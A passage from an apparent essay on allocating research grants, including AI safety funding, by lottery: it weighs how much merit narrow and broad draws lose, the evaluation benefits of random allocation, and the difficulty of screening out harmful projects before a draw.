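A narrow lottery loses only about 4 per cent of the merit and of the value. Drawing all the winners from the top fifth loses 20 per cent of the merit and 40 per cent of the value, because it often passes over the few best proposals. The objection therefore applies mainly to broad lotteries. The NIH results are consistent with this, since nearly all the predictive power of the scores came from the top 2 per cent.

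Choosing grants by lottery would lower measured agreement between funders, because two funders who drew separately from the same shortlist would choose different winners. Lotteries do save funders time, since reviewers no longer have to argue over differences they can't detect. They also make it easier to learn what the funding did. Winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck, so a later difference between two large enough groups would be due to the money. Such a comparison could show how a grant affects a researcher's output or career, but not how it affects existential risk, because nobody has a measure for that.

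The threshold also needs more care in AI safety than in most fields. A methodologically sound proposal may do nothing for safety, or may speed up dangerous capabilities, and a draw gives a harmful project the same chance as any other on the shortlist. Someone has to remove harmful projects before the draw, and reviewers may be no better at agreeing on which projects those are. When one NeurIPS committee flagged a paper for ethics review in 2021, the other flagged it only 13 per cent of the time.
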